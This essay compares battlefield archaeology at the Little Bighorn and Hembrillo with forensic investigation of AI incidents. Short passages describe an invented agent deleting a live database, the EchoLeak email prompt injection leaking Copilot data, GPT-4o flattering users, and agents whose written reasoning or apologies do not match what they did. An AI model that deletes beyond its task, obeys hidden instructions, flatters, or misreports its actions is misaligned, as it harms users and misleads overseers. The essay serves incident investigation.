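# Investigating AI incidents from logs and weights: what battlefield archaeology can and cannot offer

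## What do a battlefield and a failed AI system have in common?

Battlefield archaeology studies battles through the objects they left behind and the ground where they took place. The investigation of AI incidents is much younger and works from computer records. An AI incident, broadly defined, is an event in which an AI system's behaviour caused harm or came close to it. In both fields, investigators study an event in which something went wrong, the people who know most about it have a stake in how it is explained, and only part of the evidence survives.

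An officer who loses a company of soldiers also writes the report explaining the loss, so he has a stake in what readers conclude. With AI, the equivalent author is usually the system's developer. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that developers have full access to their own systems and records, but "poor incentives to share some of their findings externally". Outsiders rely on public incident databases, which draw on news articles and voluntary submissions and mostly lack the records that would reveal a cause. An account is interested if its author gains or loses by what others believe. A developer's interested account may be honest and entirely correct, but a reader with no other evidence cannot tell whether it is.

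### Traces and accounts

Military historians who work from documents rely on people's accounts of a battle, such as dispatches, letters, memoirs and inquiry transcripts. Battlefield archaeologists read the same papers, but they also record what is in the soil. Douglas Scott, a US National Park Service archaeologist, is best known for surveying the Little Bighorn, where Lakota and Cheyenne fighters defeated George Custer's cavalry in 1876. In an interview with Rose (2005), in *The Archaeology of Battlefields*, he described written records and oral traditions as "usually accurate but not necessarily precise". For example, a survivor may be right that the line gave way but vague about where. The finds are a separate body of data that archaeologists can use to corroborate or test what people said.

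Scott uses the finds to judge which testimony deserves weight, not to replace testimony. At several battlefields from wars between the army and American Indians, his teams found that Indian testimony described the battle much more accurately than the army's accounts did.

A trace is anything an event left behind that someone can examine later, such as a cartridge case, while an account is what a participant says happened. Nobody makes a cartridge case to describe an event, although an archaeologist can still misinterpret one.

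### An invented incident

To see what traces an AI incident would leave, suppose a furniture wholesaler uses an AI assistant for office chores. On Friday evening the office manager types a request to clear out the old test customers before Monday. On Monday morning the firm's real customer database is gone.

The assistant is built around a model, a program that takes in text and computes, piece by piece, what text should come next. Its output depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers determined by training. The developer's computers run the model over huge quantities of text and adjust the weights slightly whenever a prediction is off. A later stage often uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, human raters or an automatic checker score the attempts, and the training program shifts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This can reinforce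 the wrong behaviour. Ezell and colleagues give the example of users who approve of agreeable answers over correct ones. Similarly, a training process might reward finishing office jobs and never reward stopping to ask.

Training is expensive and may take several attempts, so developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the evidence that AI systems leave at each stage of their development and use. It recommends that investigators use checkpoints to see how a model changed during training.

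The wholesaler always uses the model as part of a larger system. Staeves and colleagues note that this is true even for people who think they are talking directly to ChatGPT or Claude. The larger system includes a web interface, input checks and output processing. The text that reaches the model is the prompt. It contains the manager's request and usually a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation. A small change to the system prompt can have large effects. In May 2025, a modified system prompt led Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

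The assistant is also an agent, meaning an AI model that acts through tools over many steps. The model only produces text. When that text is a tool call, such as a request to run a database command, the surrounding software runs the command and returns the result to the model as the basis for its next step. The software also keeps a log, a time-stamped record of what it received and did. The wholesaler's log might show the manager's message at 18:41, a call that lists the available databases at 18:42, and a command that deletes the real customer database at 18:43.

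The story is plausible. Ezell and colleagues cite a case reported in 2024 by Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, in which an agent with remote access to a user's computer made unintended changes and left it unusable. The wholesaler's loss would also count as an AI incident under the definition they quote from the OECD, an intergovernmental policy organisation, which includes harm to property. If the manager had cancelled the job in time, the OECD would have classed the event as a "hazard" instead, but an investigator would want much the same log.

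By Monday afternoon, everyone involved has their own account of what happened. The manager remembers asking for only the test records. The firm that sold the assistant points to the wholesaler's settings, which gave the assistant full rights over every database. The model's developer says the model followed its instructions. When someone questions the assistant, it produces a fluent apology for mistaking the live database for the test copy.

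All four are accounts, and the agent's apology is not more trustworthy because the agent itself carried out the deletion. A model composes an answer about Friday the same way it composes any other text, from whatever the software gives it on Monday, which may not include Friday's log. Many agents also write out their reasoning before they act, but Ezell and colleagues caution that this reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action. A line of reasoning in the log is therefore a trace of the model producing those words at 18:42, and also an account of why the deletion followed. Similarly, the paper and postmark of an officer's letter can place the writer in a certain fort on a certain day, but the contents are still the officer's account.

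### What happened, why, and who is responsible

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes the investigator's job as reconstructing what the system did, why it did it, and who or what is responsible. In ordinary talk, people often merge these questions. Someone who says "the agent went rogue," for example, answers all three without giving evidence for any.

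Traces are most useful for establishing what happened. The wholesaler's log gives the order of the commands, the database server may have its own record, and an old backup shows what was there before. A cartridge case likewise shows that someone fired a certain type of weapon and where the case ended up.

It is harder to establish why an incident happened than what happened. For example, researchers found a flaw, called EchoLeak, that let an email with hidden instructions make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, give away confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and the public advisories describe the attack. They don't establish why it worked, and different faults would call for different repairs. According to Ezell and colleagues, the system may have failed to tell the hidden commands from a trusted user's requests, or it may have registered the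 difference and complied anyway.

Giving investigators full access would help, but it would not guarantee an explanation. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively. OpenAI had the weights, the training data and the records of every change, yet its explanation was tentative. It said that several changes that had each looked beneficial "may have played a part" in combination. *Forensic Discovery* (Farmer and Venema, 2005), an older computer forensics manual on analysing break-ins, focuses on reconstructing past events and generally leaves the reasons for them outside its scope.

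Archaeologists are a little bolder, because they can reason from patterns. Scott told Rose that the distribution of finds can reveal where commanders lost control and a unit began to fall apart. This partly explains a defeat, but archaeologists can only infer it from many objects together, not from a single bullet.

Traces can only partly establish who is responsible. The wholesaler's records may show who gave the agent permission to delete databases, and when. But it takes contracts, law and opinions about reasonable care to judge whether a careful firm would have given that permission, or whether the seller should have made such a setting impossible. Scott has met this limit too, in the forensic investigations he has worked on since 1993 in countries recovering from conflict. Such work only occasionally brings a perpetrator to court. More often it produces a physical record that later writers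 cannot contradict without ignoring the evidence. For many AI incidents, a realistic aim may be to establish the sequence of events firmly enough that the argument about blame has to start from it.

### Earlier uses of the word

Nobody appears to have compared battlefield archaeology with the investigation of AI incidents at any length. The two fields developed separately, but both drew on forensic science. Baggili and Behzadan (2019) proposed the investigation of AI failures as a discipline in *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*, taking their inspiration from cyber forensics, the examination of computers for legal evidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun likewise start from the standard procedures of digital forensics and extend them to weights, prompts and tool calls. Battlefield archaeologists drew on a different branch of forensic science. Scott learned to match cartridge cases to guns from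 the firearms examiners of the Nebraska State Patrol.

The word "archaeology", on the other hand, is common in software work, mostly as a loose synonym for digging through old material. Graves's *Digital archaeology* is a general textbook on digital forensics. *Incident Archaeology* (Byrum, 2023), presented at SREcon, a conference for engineers who keep large online services running, describes how staff at Spotify searched their accumulated incident reports for patterns. The "artifacts" that Byrum recommends collecting are these reports, which are accounts of incidents rather than traces left by them. The difference matters because a timeline built from the reports would mostly have shown the form's default times, not when the incidents happened. The form filled in the start and end times automatically and 75% of users never adjusted them, so nobody knew what the times meant.

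Some borrowings are more careful. Casey (2018), in *Digital Stratigraphy*, adapts the archaeological study of layers to how computers store files on a disk. In one dispute over a document's date, the file's position showed that someone had saved it after a routine program rearranged the disk, which was later than the claimed creation date. This is archaeological reasoning in a strict sense, because the file's location was stronger evidence than its stated date, but it applies only to storage media. More recently, *Spectral Archaeology* (2026) used the name for a technique that infers how developers trained a model from patterns in its attention, the part of the computation that relates the words of a text to one another.

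The closest earlier work is *(Im)material culture* (2021), in which Harfield, a cybersecurity scholar, and Schofield, an archaeologist, argue for an archaeology of cybercrime. They reexamine a break-in at the Australian National University in late 2018, in which the intruders spent about six weeks on the network and wiped logs to hide what data they had taken. Harfield and Schofield treat the wiped logs as an excavator treats a ditch, where the missing material is itself evidence of someone's work. This idea applies well to AI. However, the article does not discuss battlefields, and it mentions AI only in a list of possible actors. It also barely discusses testing accounts from interested parties against finds, the practice that makes battlefields such a promising comparison.

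There are still reasons to be cautious about the comparison. Scott warned Rose that ideas from archaeology "do not translate freely" into forensic work on graves and war crimes, even though both fields deal with physical remains. Two differences look especially troublesome for AI. The first is that people can edit logs. Collectors carry off cartridge cases and ploughs shift them, but faking a convincing scatter of several thousand across a hillside would take a great deal of work. Changing a line in an unprotected log may take seconds, and whoever has the access to do it is often the party whose conduct is in doubt.

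The other difference is that an AI system can run again. No one can refight the Little Bighorn with Custer's column a mile further north, but a developer that kept the weights and the prompt can run the wholesaler's agent on a copy of the same database, change one word of the request, and see whether the customer records survive. It is less clear how much a second run reveals about the first, because the same request may not produce the same behaviour twice. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list several reasons for this, including randomness in how models generate text and unannounced updates by the provider.

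## How do archaeologists turn scattered bullets into a sequence of events?

The Little Bighorn is a good example of the method because no soldier survived its most famous episode to describe it. On 25 June 1876 Custer split his regiment as it neared a large Lakota and Cheyenne village. Major Marcus Reno attacked the southern end of the village with three companies, and the warriors drove them back across the river and up the bluffs. Captain Frederick Benteen's men joined them there, and the warriors kept both groups pinned down until 27 June. Custer had meanwhile ridden north with five companies. About 210 men died in that part of the battle, some four miles from Reno's position. The last soldier to see them alive was a trumpeter whom Custer sent back with a message.

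The park's tour road crosses most of the ground. It runs north from the Reno–Benteen site, the hilltop that Reno and Benteen defended, and passes the high ground at Weir Point after about a mile. It then crosses Medicine Tail Coulee, a dry valley that leads down to a ford, climbs to Calhoun Hill, and follows a ridge to Last Stand Hill where, according to tradition, Custer's remaining men made a defiant final defence.

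Cartridge cases have no timestamps, unlike the log lines in the invented case of the furniture wholesaler. Archaeologists have to work out the order of events from where objects lay, which of them came from the same gun, and which events had to come before others.

### Searching ground that looked empty

A grass fire gave archaeologists the opportunity to survey the battlefield. The fire burned on 10 August 1983, and the survey took five weeks in May and June 1984, according to the site marker transcribed in the Historical Marker Project's *1984 Archeological Survey*. Scott led the survey with another archaeologist, Richard Fox. In the National Trust for Historic Preservation's *Q&A with Little Bighorn Archaeologist Douglas Scott* (2014), Scott recalled that the team first walked in lines, looking at the ground, and found nothing, although the grass was less than an inch high. Volunteers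 with metal detectors then found 110 artefacts in the first hour.

As the work went on, metal detecting continued to find far more than visual inspection. Connor and Scott (1998) report in *Metal Detector Use in Archaeology* that visual inspection of about 1,200 acres in and around the park found fewer than ten metal objects, while systematic detecting on the same land found more than 5,000.

Archaeologists often look for buried sites with shovel tests, small holes that they dig at regular intervals. To test this method, Scott used a computer to lay a grid of imaginary holes over the map of detector finds. He told Rose that fewer than 10 of the 5,000 artefacts fell inside a hole, while the version he published with Connor gives under 1% of the finds, or fewer than 50. The difference may come from the spacing, since Scott tried holes 5 and 10 metres apart. A hole half a metre square every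 10 metres samples one four-hundredth of the ground, which would catch about a dozen of 5,000 objects on average, compared with about 50 for holes every 5 metres. Even the 10-metre grid would have required 45,500 holes.

Someone who had dug a few hundred of those holes could reasonably have concluded that the battlefield was empty. Fox writes in *Native and “Newcomer”* that before the survey, battlefields were generally thought to have little interpretive value. Failing to find something is good evidence that it isn't there only if the method would probably have found it. Connor and Scott describe a Civil War camp in Missouri where shovel tests found no objects from the war but metal detectors later did. Detectors also miss things, because the usual ones reach only about 30 centimetres into the soil and do not register bone, leather or wood.

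### Keeping each object's place

In the early surveys, detector operators walked side by side about 5 metres apart, each sweeping a strip up to 2 metres wide, so they searched roughly 35% of the ground. They marked every signal with a flag and moved on. A second crew uncovered each object but left it in place. A third crew measured its position and gave it a number before picking it up.

This slow routine protects the find context, meaning where an object lay and what lay near it. A single army cartridge case from the Little Bighorn has almost no value as evidence, because historians already know that soldiers fired there. It becomes useful when an archaeologist can place it in a row of others along a crest, with warriors' bullets in the soil around it.

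In the 1940s Edward Luce, the battlefield's first National Park Service superintendent, plotted his own and other people's finds on an enlarged map and tried to infer behaviour from their spacing (Scott 2010, *Uncovering History*). About 150 cartridge cases lay in small groups along a line, which suggested to Luce that perhaps 40 men had fought there on foot. Elsewhere single cases lay 9 or 10 feet apart, and he took these to be from shots fired by men on horseback.

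Luce may have been right, but nobody can now check. He marked the finds as crosses that cannot be linked to particular objects in any collection, so a modern examiner cannot put the 150 cases under a microscope to see whether they came from 40 carbines or from 10. Most relic hunters, by contrast, left their families and museums with the objects but little better than hearsay about where they were found.

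### Identifying the gun

When a gun fires, the firing pin dents the base of the cartridge, and the spiral grooves inside the barrel scratch the bullet on its way out. Every gun of a certain type leaves some of the same marks, which firearms examiners call class characteristics. For example, the Henry rifle struck the rim of the cartridge with two wedge-shaped pins on opposite sides. The Winchester Model 1866 did the same with pins of the same shape and size, so these marks narrow the gun down only to these two models.

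Individual characteristics are marks that only one gun leaves, because manufacture and wear give each firing pin and barrel its own small flaws. The examiner looks for these marks with a comparison microscope, which shows two objects side by side. If they match on two cartridges, the examiner can tell that the same gun fired both, even without having the gun. If only the class characteristics match, the evidence is much weaker. For example, a surviving Sharps rifle that a warrior named Iron Shirt surrendered in 1877 could have fired two of the cases from the battlefield, but so could other rifles of its type.

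The results changed the understanding of how well the warriors were armed. *Firearms*, a National Park Service page about the project, lists 47 types of gun and at least 415 individual guns on their side. The true number was probably higher, because round lead balls from old muzzle-loading guns are hard to tell apart and the team counted balls of the same calibre as coming from one gun.

A single cartridge case can also record several events. Scott (2006), in *Archeological Mitigation of the Federal Lands Highway Program Plan to Rehabilitate Tour Road*, describes one with the marks of three guns. One Spencer carbine struck it twice and another struck it three times without setting it off, before a Joslyn carbine finally fired it.

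However, the type of cartridge is a poor guide to who fired it. The team found army cases that had split along their length because someone had fired them in guns with a wider chamber. Soldiers carried carbines of the right size, so the shooters were probably warriors using captured ammunition.

### Where the shooter stood and where the bullet went

A cartridge case drops near the person who fired it, because the shooter has to clear it from the gun before loading the next round. The bullet ends up at or beyond the target. Archaeologists can therefore use cases to locate shooters and bullets to locate what they were aiming at. But a revolver holds its empty cases until the owner reloads, perhaps somewhere else, and a muzzle-loader leaves no case at all.

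Archaeologists learn the most from cases and bullets when they study them together. In Deep Coulee, a ravine below Calhoun Hill, Scott's teams found 28 bullets of the army's .45 calibre but only two fired army carbine cases, along with cases from the warriors' guns. Soldiers evidently fired into the ravine much more than out of it. The teams also found spurs, a currycomb and other cavalry equipment, so soldiers had been in the ravine themselves. Most likely, soldiers passed through it on their way to the hill, losing some gear, and warriors then occupied it and came under fire from above.

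A bullet's condition gives a rough idea of how far it travelled. In a later survey along the tour road, nearly 40% of the bullets from both sides had little or no damage, which suggests they had lost most of their speed before they landed. About 20% of the soldiers' bullets had hit something at high speed, compared with 30 to 35% of the warriors'. Scott notes that this agrees with accounts in which the warriors fired from a distance at first and closed in when few soldiers were left to shoot back.

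### Following a gun across the field

Once examiners can recognise a gun by the marks it leaves on cartridge cases, and every case has a position on the map, they can follow the gun from place to place. At Calhoun Hill, the matching cases also show the order of events. Warriors fired at least 55 different guns from Greasy Grass Ridge, south-west of the hill. Some of the cases found on the ridge came from the same guns as cases found at the soldiers' position on the hill. The warriors could not have stood on the hill while the soldiers held it, so they must have fired from the ridge first and overrun the hill afterwards.

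Other matches show that a gun was fired in two places, but not in which order. North of Weir Point, Scott's team found a .44-40 case, a type that Winchester made for its Model 1873 repeating rifle. Under the microscope, it matched a case that the 1984 survey had found at Calhoun Hill, roughly three miles away. The same rifle was therefore used in both fights, almost certainly by a warrior, since the army did not issue repeating rifles. The order comes from the testimony of soldiers at Weir Point, who saw the warriors turn south towards them after defeating Custer. On that evidence, the rifle went from Calhoun Hill to Weir Point.

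Five .45-55 cases, from the army's carbine ammunition, came from one gun and form a longer trail. Two lay well north of Weir Point, one near it, and two further south, close to the Reno–Benteen site. Officers testified that Company D rode out past Weir Point, came back to it, and then retreated to the hilltop under fire. The cases fit that route and probably mark one soldier's path along it.

A trail of matching cartridge cases probably follows one soldier, but a match identifies only the gun, not the person holding it. Warriors took many carbines that day, and a soldier could pick up a dead man's weapon. The inference is safer when many guns show the same movement. On the slopes north of the Reno–Benteen site, the team used cases to trace twelve carbines from a hill to a lower knoll, and then to the part of the perimeter that Company K held. Officers had described Company K covering the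 end of the retreat over that ground. One carbine might have changed hands, but it is unlikely that twelve did and still ended up in Company K's position.

Captured guns can also help establish the order of events, since a warrior had to take a carbine before he could fire it. But the warriors had already captured army weapons from Reno's men that afternoon, and possibly in a battle on Rosebud Creek about a week earlier. An army carbine in a warrior's position on Custer's field therefore does not prove that any of Custer's men had fallen by then.

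### What happened to the ground afterwards

All of this assumes that the finds still lie roughly where they fell. The American archaeologist Michael Schiffer, writing mainly in the 1970s and 1980s, argued that archaeologists should not simply assume this. He used the term "formation processes" for everything that adds, removes or moves traces between the original event and the investigation, including natural processes such as erosion and decay as well as human activity.

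The Little Bighorn battlefield has changed since 1876. The river's bends have shifted, and road builders in the late 1930s cut into some slopes and filled in others. They damaged about 1,000 metres of the route so heavily that Scott left that stretch out of the tour-road survey. A crew later shot battle scenes for the 1970 film *Little Big Man* near the mouth of Medicine Tail Coulee, where soldiers and warriors had fought. Archaeologists there now find blank cartridges from the film and hairpins that held the actors' wigs in place.

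Dates of manufacture help to remove much of this later material. The team could discard a type of army bullet first made several years after the battle, and a belt buckle of a model the army introduced in late 1876. But the method fails when an object was made before the battle and dropped afterwards. The tour-road survey recovered a metal band from the barrel of a Model 1873 carbine, the kind Custer's men carried. It was probably lost in the battle, but an actor or re-enactor with an antique gun could also have dropped it.

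Traces of separate events can mix during the battle itself. Reno's and Benteen's men gathered on their hilltop, rode out to Weir Point, then returned to the hilltop and fought there until the next day. Hundreds of bullets and cases from these episodes lie together in the shallow soil. Scott's team could map them but could not separate the early defence from the later one.

Removal is the hardest process to correct for, because missing objects leave no record of their own. For Last Stand Hill, a written account of one removal survives. Philetus Norris, an explorer and newspaper owner, visited in 1877 to recover the bones of a friend, a scout who had died in the valley. By his own account, he carried away "fully one hundred carbine cartridge shells" from around the place where Custer fell. That is more than the 79 fired carbine cases found in the whole tour-road survey, which covered four and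 a half miles, and thousands of visitors came after Norris. Scott found the passage in Norris's notebook and points out that earlier researchers had overlooked it.

### Did Custer's men make a last stand?

Fox's *Archaeology, History, and Custer's Last Battle* (1993) is the most ambitious attempt to read behaviour from the finds. He starts from the idea that people mostly act in patterned ways, so what they leave behind should be patterned too. Soldiers are an especially good case because drill makes their behaviour more regular than most people's. Fox used research into the tactics of the period to build his stability/disintegration model, which links the state of a fighting unit to the traces it should leave.

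A stable unit keeps its formation and follows orders. Cavalrymen who fought on foot were supposed to form a skirmish line, with several yards between men. Each man should then leave his own small group of cases, and the groups should form a line with fairly even gaps. When a unit disintegrates, the men stop acting together, and frightened soldiers crowd towards one another or run. Their cases lie in bunches, and there are often few of them, because men who are huddling or running shoot less. Lieutenant Edward Godfrey's company began to disintegrate during the retreat from Weir Point. His men bunched up and fired less until he got them back into skirmish order.

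Fox reconstructed the battle from the finds before turning to the written accounts. This was a sensible precaution, since there are enough accounts of the Little Bighorn to support almost any theory. But it was not a blind test, because he knew how the battle ended and, as he acknowledges, had already read other descriptions of it.

His doctoral thesis, *Discerning history through archaeology* (Fox, 1988), concludes that Custer's battalion was on the offensive at first and paused before attacking, with only light fighting while it waited. It then lost cohesion early in the serious fighting and put up little resistance after that. In the later book, Fox places the turning point in a ravine near Calhoun Hill, where Company C charged the warriors and met far greater numbers. When the charge failed, Lieutenant James Calhoun had to split his company's line to support the retreating men, and his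 position collapsed as well.

This rules out an organised last stand. A determined defence of Last Stand Hill should have left many army cartridge cases there, but the archaeologists found very few. The Independent's *Custer's heroic image collapses under investigation* reported that, in their view, the soldiers never made such a defence and the two sides probably did not fight hand to hand there. A metal-detector survey is weak evidence against hand-to-hand fighting, because it can't detect wooden and stone clubs.

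Norris's hundred cases are a serious problem for the first half of the argument. If souvenir hunters took most of the cases from the hill, we can't judge from the small number there now how much the soldiers fired. Scott thinks they fired a good deal, because army bullets in the ground around the hill point back towards it, and bullets buried in the surrounding slopes were much harder for visitors to collect than brass lying on a famous summit. Heavy firing doesn't establish the traditional last stand, since a crowd of frightened men can also fire many shots. Without knowing where Norris picked up each case, nobody can say whether the men who fired them stood in a line or a huddle. But if the scarcity of cases no longer counts as evidence, Fox's conclusion depends more heavily on the patterns further south, around Calhoun Hill, and on the testimony he used to interpret them.

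The two archaeologists also differ over what happened between those places. The warriors' guns can be traced to several parts of the field, sometimes as much as a mile apart, but few of the soldiers' guns can. Scott concludes that the soldiers mostly fought and died in their positions, with little sign of a running fight. This doesn't rule out Fox's version, because a man who runs without shooting leaves no cases to match. One carbine was fired both near Calhoun Hill and near Last Stand Hill. Scott suggests that a survivor of Company C may have raced along the ridge with it to join his comrades, or that a warrior may have captured it. The first explanation fits Fox's version well, but the evidence doesn't show which is right.

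Their clearest disagreement is about how far north Custer went before the end. Fox thinks Custer rode past Last Stand Hill to the river, looking for a way into the village, before the warriors forced him back. The project's annotated *Bibliography* identifies this as a departure from earlier views. Scott accepts a move north, but only to the end of the ridge just outside the park, and sees no archaeological evidence that Custer went farther. Both men worked on the original survey and know the finds well. Riders who went to the river and back without much shooting would have left very little metal, so more metal detecting may not settle the question.

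The quarrel is at least productive, because other people can follow it. Mark Baumler, an archaeologist at the Montana Historical Society, found Fox's book convincing. In *Review of Archaeology, History, and Custer's Last Battle* (1994), he also praised Fox for presenting the evidence in enough detail to be inspected, and called the book an "open invitation" to other archaeologists to reinterpret the data.

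### A test twenty years later

In 2004 the park planned to rebuild the tour road, and the law required an archaeological survey first. Scott's team spent six days in September searching a strip 20 metres wide on each side of the road. The operators walked only 2 metres apart, so they covered nearly all of the ground, compared with about a third in the 1980s. The work also tested the 1980s surveys. If their sample was fair, a full search should find about twice as many new objects as they had, in the same places and in similar proportions.

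Scott reports 337 artefacts or groups of artefacts from 320 spots, close to what he had expected. The 1984 sample accounted for 30% of the combined total along the ridge and Greasy Grass Ridge, and the figure was about 33% at the Reno–Benteen site. Both are near the 35% of the ground that the first teams had searched. Calhoun Hill produced only 28 new finds, compared with more than 100 in 1984, but the first team had swept it twice at close spacing and had left less behind. Nobody found a new position for either side or a new type of gun, and the areas that had produced almost no finds before produced almost none this time.

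The survey could have shown that the first map of the battle was wrong, for example by finding a dense cluster of cases in one of the supposed gaps. But the same archaeologist ran it with the same kind of instrument, so it could not expose an error that both surveys shared, such as one caused by collectors stripping a patch before 1984. It also tested where the soldiers were more than how they behaved. Fox and Scott agree on most of the positions, and a second set of finds in the same places does not favour either man's account of the behaviour.

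The survey found cases in Medicine Tail Coulee from two carbines that had also fired on or near Calhoun Hill. This does not fit the usual account, because historians generally hold that Companies E and F went down the coulee towards the ford, while Companies C and L later held the hill. Scott suggests that men of Companies C and L may have come under fire in the coulee as well, or that men of Companies E and F were still shooting when they rejoined the others. He prefers the second explanation. The cases alone cannot rule out that a warrior fired a captured carbine in both places.

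## What happens when the finds contradict the official report?

Archaeologists at the Little Bighorn had to rely on finds in place of reports from the soldiers who died there. The officers at Hembrillo Basin in southern New Mexico survived, but their accounts conflict with one another and with what archaeologists later found.

In April 1880 the US Army set out to attack Victorio, a Chiricahua Apache leader whose people had been camping in the basin for months. Colonel Edward Hatch planned to close in from several directions at once. Many of his men belonged to the Ninth Cavalry, a Black regiment known as the "Buffalo Soldiers" and led by white officers. A company of the white Sixth Cavalry and about 100 Apache scouts were to come from the west, but a faulty pump at a well delayed the western advance by a day. The new orders never reached Captain Carroll of the Ninth, who was approaching from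 the east.

Carroll's battalion therefore fought alone at first. On 5 April Lieutenant John Conline, scouting ahead with about 30 men, skirmished for about two hours in the canyon that leads into the basin from the east. The next evening Carroll rode in from the north with 71 men, and between 150 and 200 Apache fighters pinned them to a low ridge overnight. Two relief forces reached them on the morning of 7 April: two more companies of the Ninth, including Conline's, and the western column under Captain Curwen McClellan of the Sixth. Victorio's fighters then fell back, holding off the soldiers while their families escaped.

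The basin later became part of a missile range, and its isolation protected the site. The archaeologist Karl Laumbach and his colleagues at Human Systems Research, a non-profit, began recording the site in 1988, according to the White Sands Missile Range Museum's *Human Systems Research Historical Monographs*. A local travel page, Bob and Wilma's *The Hembrillo Battlefield*, says that 59 volunteers helped search 900 acres, and that a second survey in 2004 looked for the site of Conline's skirmish.

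### Lieutenant Conline's line

Conline rewrote his story at least three times, changing some of the details. The White Sands Missile Range Museum's *The Path to Hembrillo* compares a version from just after the fight with an article he wrote more than two decades later. In the early version, he had orders to find Victorio and found the tracks of 50 horses and about 100 cattle at the mouth of the canyon. In the article, he mentioned "10 or more" cattle and described a rapid march of 37 miles to the canyon. One historian took this to mean that Conline already knew where Victorio was, but the museum doubts it.

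Conline described a strong position. He wrote that his men formed a curved line across the canyon, with each end against a steep wall so that nobody could get around it. He posted a lookout about 400 yards in front. The Apache tried several times to turn his flank, and his men drove them back each time.

The finds put the soldiers' whole line on the south side of the canyon. At least two Apache fired down from higher ground on its left. Several Apache used a wide, dry streambed full of boulders on its right to get behind the soldiers. Two metal arrowheads found where the soldiers had kept their horses probably came from an attempt to stampede the animals. Low ground in front let other attackers come within 30 yards. The museum concludes that the Apache would probably have overrun or outflanked the company if night had not fallen.

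The lookout was less than half as far forward as Conline claimed. Archaeologists found cartridge cases from one rifle at the lookout's post and at several places between there and the line, so the soldier evidently stopped to shoot on his way back. He could have started further out without firing, which would have left no cases there, but this is unlikely because the terrain would have hidden a man 400 yards ahead from the line.

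The arrowheads and the signs of firing from the streambed are positive evidence that the attackers had a way around the supposedly anchored line. They are stronger evidence than the lack of cartridge cases on the north side, since a flood could have washed those away.

Conline was right about much else. He did fight on foot in that canyon, with a lookout in front, against attackers who tried to get around him. This fits Scott's general view that written records are usually accurate but not precise. But imprecision alone should produce unflattering errors as well as flattering ones, and Conline's two main errors both make his position look safer and better chosen than it was. Two errors are too few to prove a motive, and in the failing light he may never have learned how exposed he was.

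Conline had a motive. The White Sands Missile Range Museum describes a career full of illness, arrest and accusation. Hatch, who commanded the operation at Hembrillo, had ordered Conline to retire or face charges, then accused him of failing to repay money he had borrowed from his men. Conline won acquittals and returned to duty just in time for the campaign, which earned him a commendation for gallant conduct.

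### Who rescued Captain Carroll?

McClellan reported that he found Carroll's men "in a helpless condition" and "completely at the mercy of the Indians". He credited the victory to the officers in his own column. A local newspaper, the *Thirty Four*, agreed a week later that Carroll would have lost most of his men without McClellan. Thomas Cruse, a lieutenant under McClellan, told much the same story in a memoir published in 1941. Neither McClellan nor Cruse mentioned that two more companies of the Ninth had arrived that morning.

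In Conline's version, those companies joined Carroll at 8:30. Soon after nine, he says, they advanced with some of the scouts and drove the Apache from a hill near the water. James Kaywaykla, a child in Victorio's camp at the time, later recalled that the Apache easily beat back the troops "until more cavalry came in from the Tularosa Basin". The Ninth's companies had been patrolling in that basin, which lies to the east, while McClellan came from the opposite side.

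Investigators can check part of this against the finds. Laumbach's report lists the guns that examiners identified from cartridge cases: 145 rifles and carbines from 728 cases, and 37 pistols from 73. (The entries for the long guns add up to 146 guns and 727 cases, a trivial difference.) The list must cover both sides, although the museum presents it as the weapons of the Apache. It includes 80 Springfields of the army's .45-55 calibre, which fired 529 of the cases, and Laumbach attributes clusters of these cases to Carroll's soldiers.

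Each of those clusters came from one gun fired several times from the same spot, so the soldiers were pinned down but still shooting. Cases from 21 pistols form a line about 60 metres long. Pistols of this kind were effective only under 100 yards, so the Apache had come close. Cases from three Henry rifles turned up both on a ridge the Apache held and near Carroll's position, which suggests some fighters began at long range and then moved in.

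Carroll's men therefore kept a line under close attack. "Helpless" is a poor description of how they fought, though it may still be a fair one of their prospects. They had almost no water, they had lost about a quarter of their animals, and Carroll had two wounds. Even the *Thirty Four*, which credited McClellan with saving them, wrote that Carroll's two companies "did nobly".

Laumbach also used astronomical data, which were independent of both the finds and the officers' accounts. The Naval Observatory told him that on 6 April the sun set at 6:31 p.m. and the moon did not rise until 4:25 the next morning, with only 8% of its face lit. Both relief forces had blamed darkness for their late arrival, and the data support this excuse, convenient as it was. Conline wrote that his column lost Carroll's trail at 10 p.m., and a surgeon with McClellan's column recalled waiting for the moon to rise.

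The cartridge cases show which positions each side occupied, including that the Apache shifted west along Victorio Ridge to meet a frontal attack and then withdrew south. They don't show which relief column persuaded Victorio to withdraw. Laumbach (2001) concludes that both columns arrived at about the same time and that Victorio quickly noticed both. McClellan's men fired on the Ninth by mistake, so the two were evidently within range of each other. McClellan put his whole command in action by 7:30, an hour before Conline said he reached Carroll, but that one-hour gap depends on two officers' timekeeping. McClellan's claim to all the credit looks unjustified, as would the same claim for the Ninth.

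### How much is an interested account worth?

The Hembrillo finds corrected Conline's account of where his men stood, but revealed little about Victorio's reasons. When Rose asked Scott whether such cases made him wonder how much history is wrong, Scott replied that the historical record is "just one data set". Archaeology adds another, which Scott considers often more precise about place and time, but that precision doesn't justify letting it automatically overrule other evidence.

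To combine such evidence, investigators can use a rule from probability theory:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before considering the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds, which take the evidence into account. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. Odds of 1 to 1 correspond to a probability of 50%, and odds of 20 to 1 to about 95%.

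After the furniture wholesaler's AI assistant deleted the real customer database, the firm that sold the assistant might blame operator error, claiming that someone at the wholesaler had labelled the database as a test copy. In this example, where all the numbers are invented, a seller in this position would blame operator error 95% of the time if it were the cause and 80% of the time if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.2, so the claim would raise a 50% probability of operator error to only 54%.

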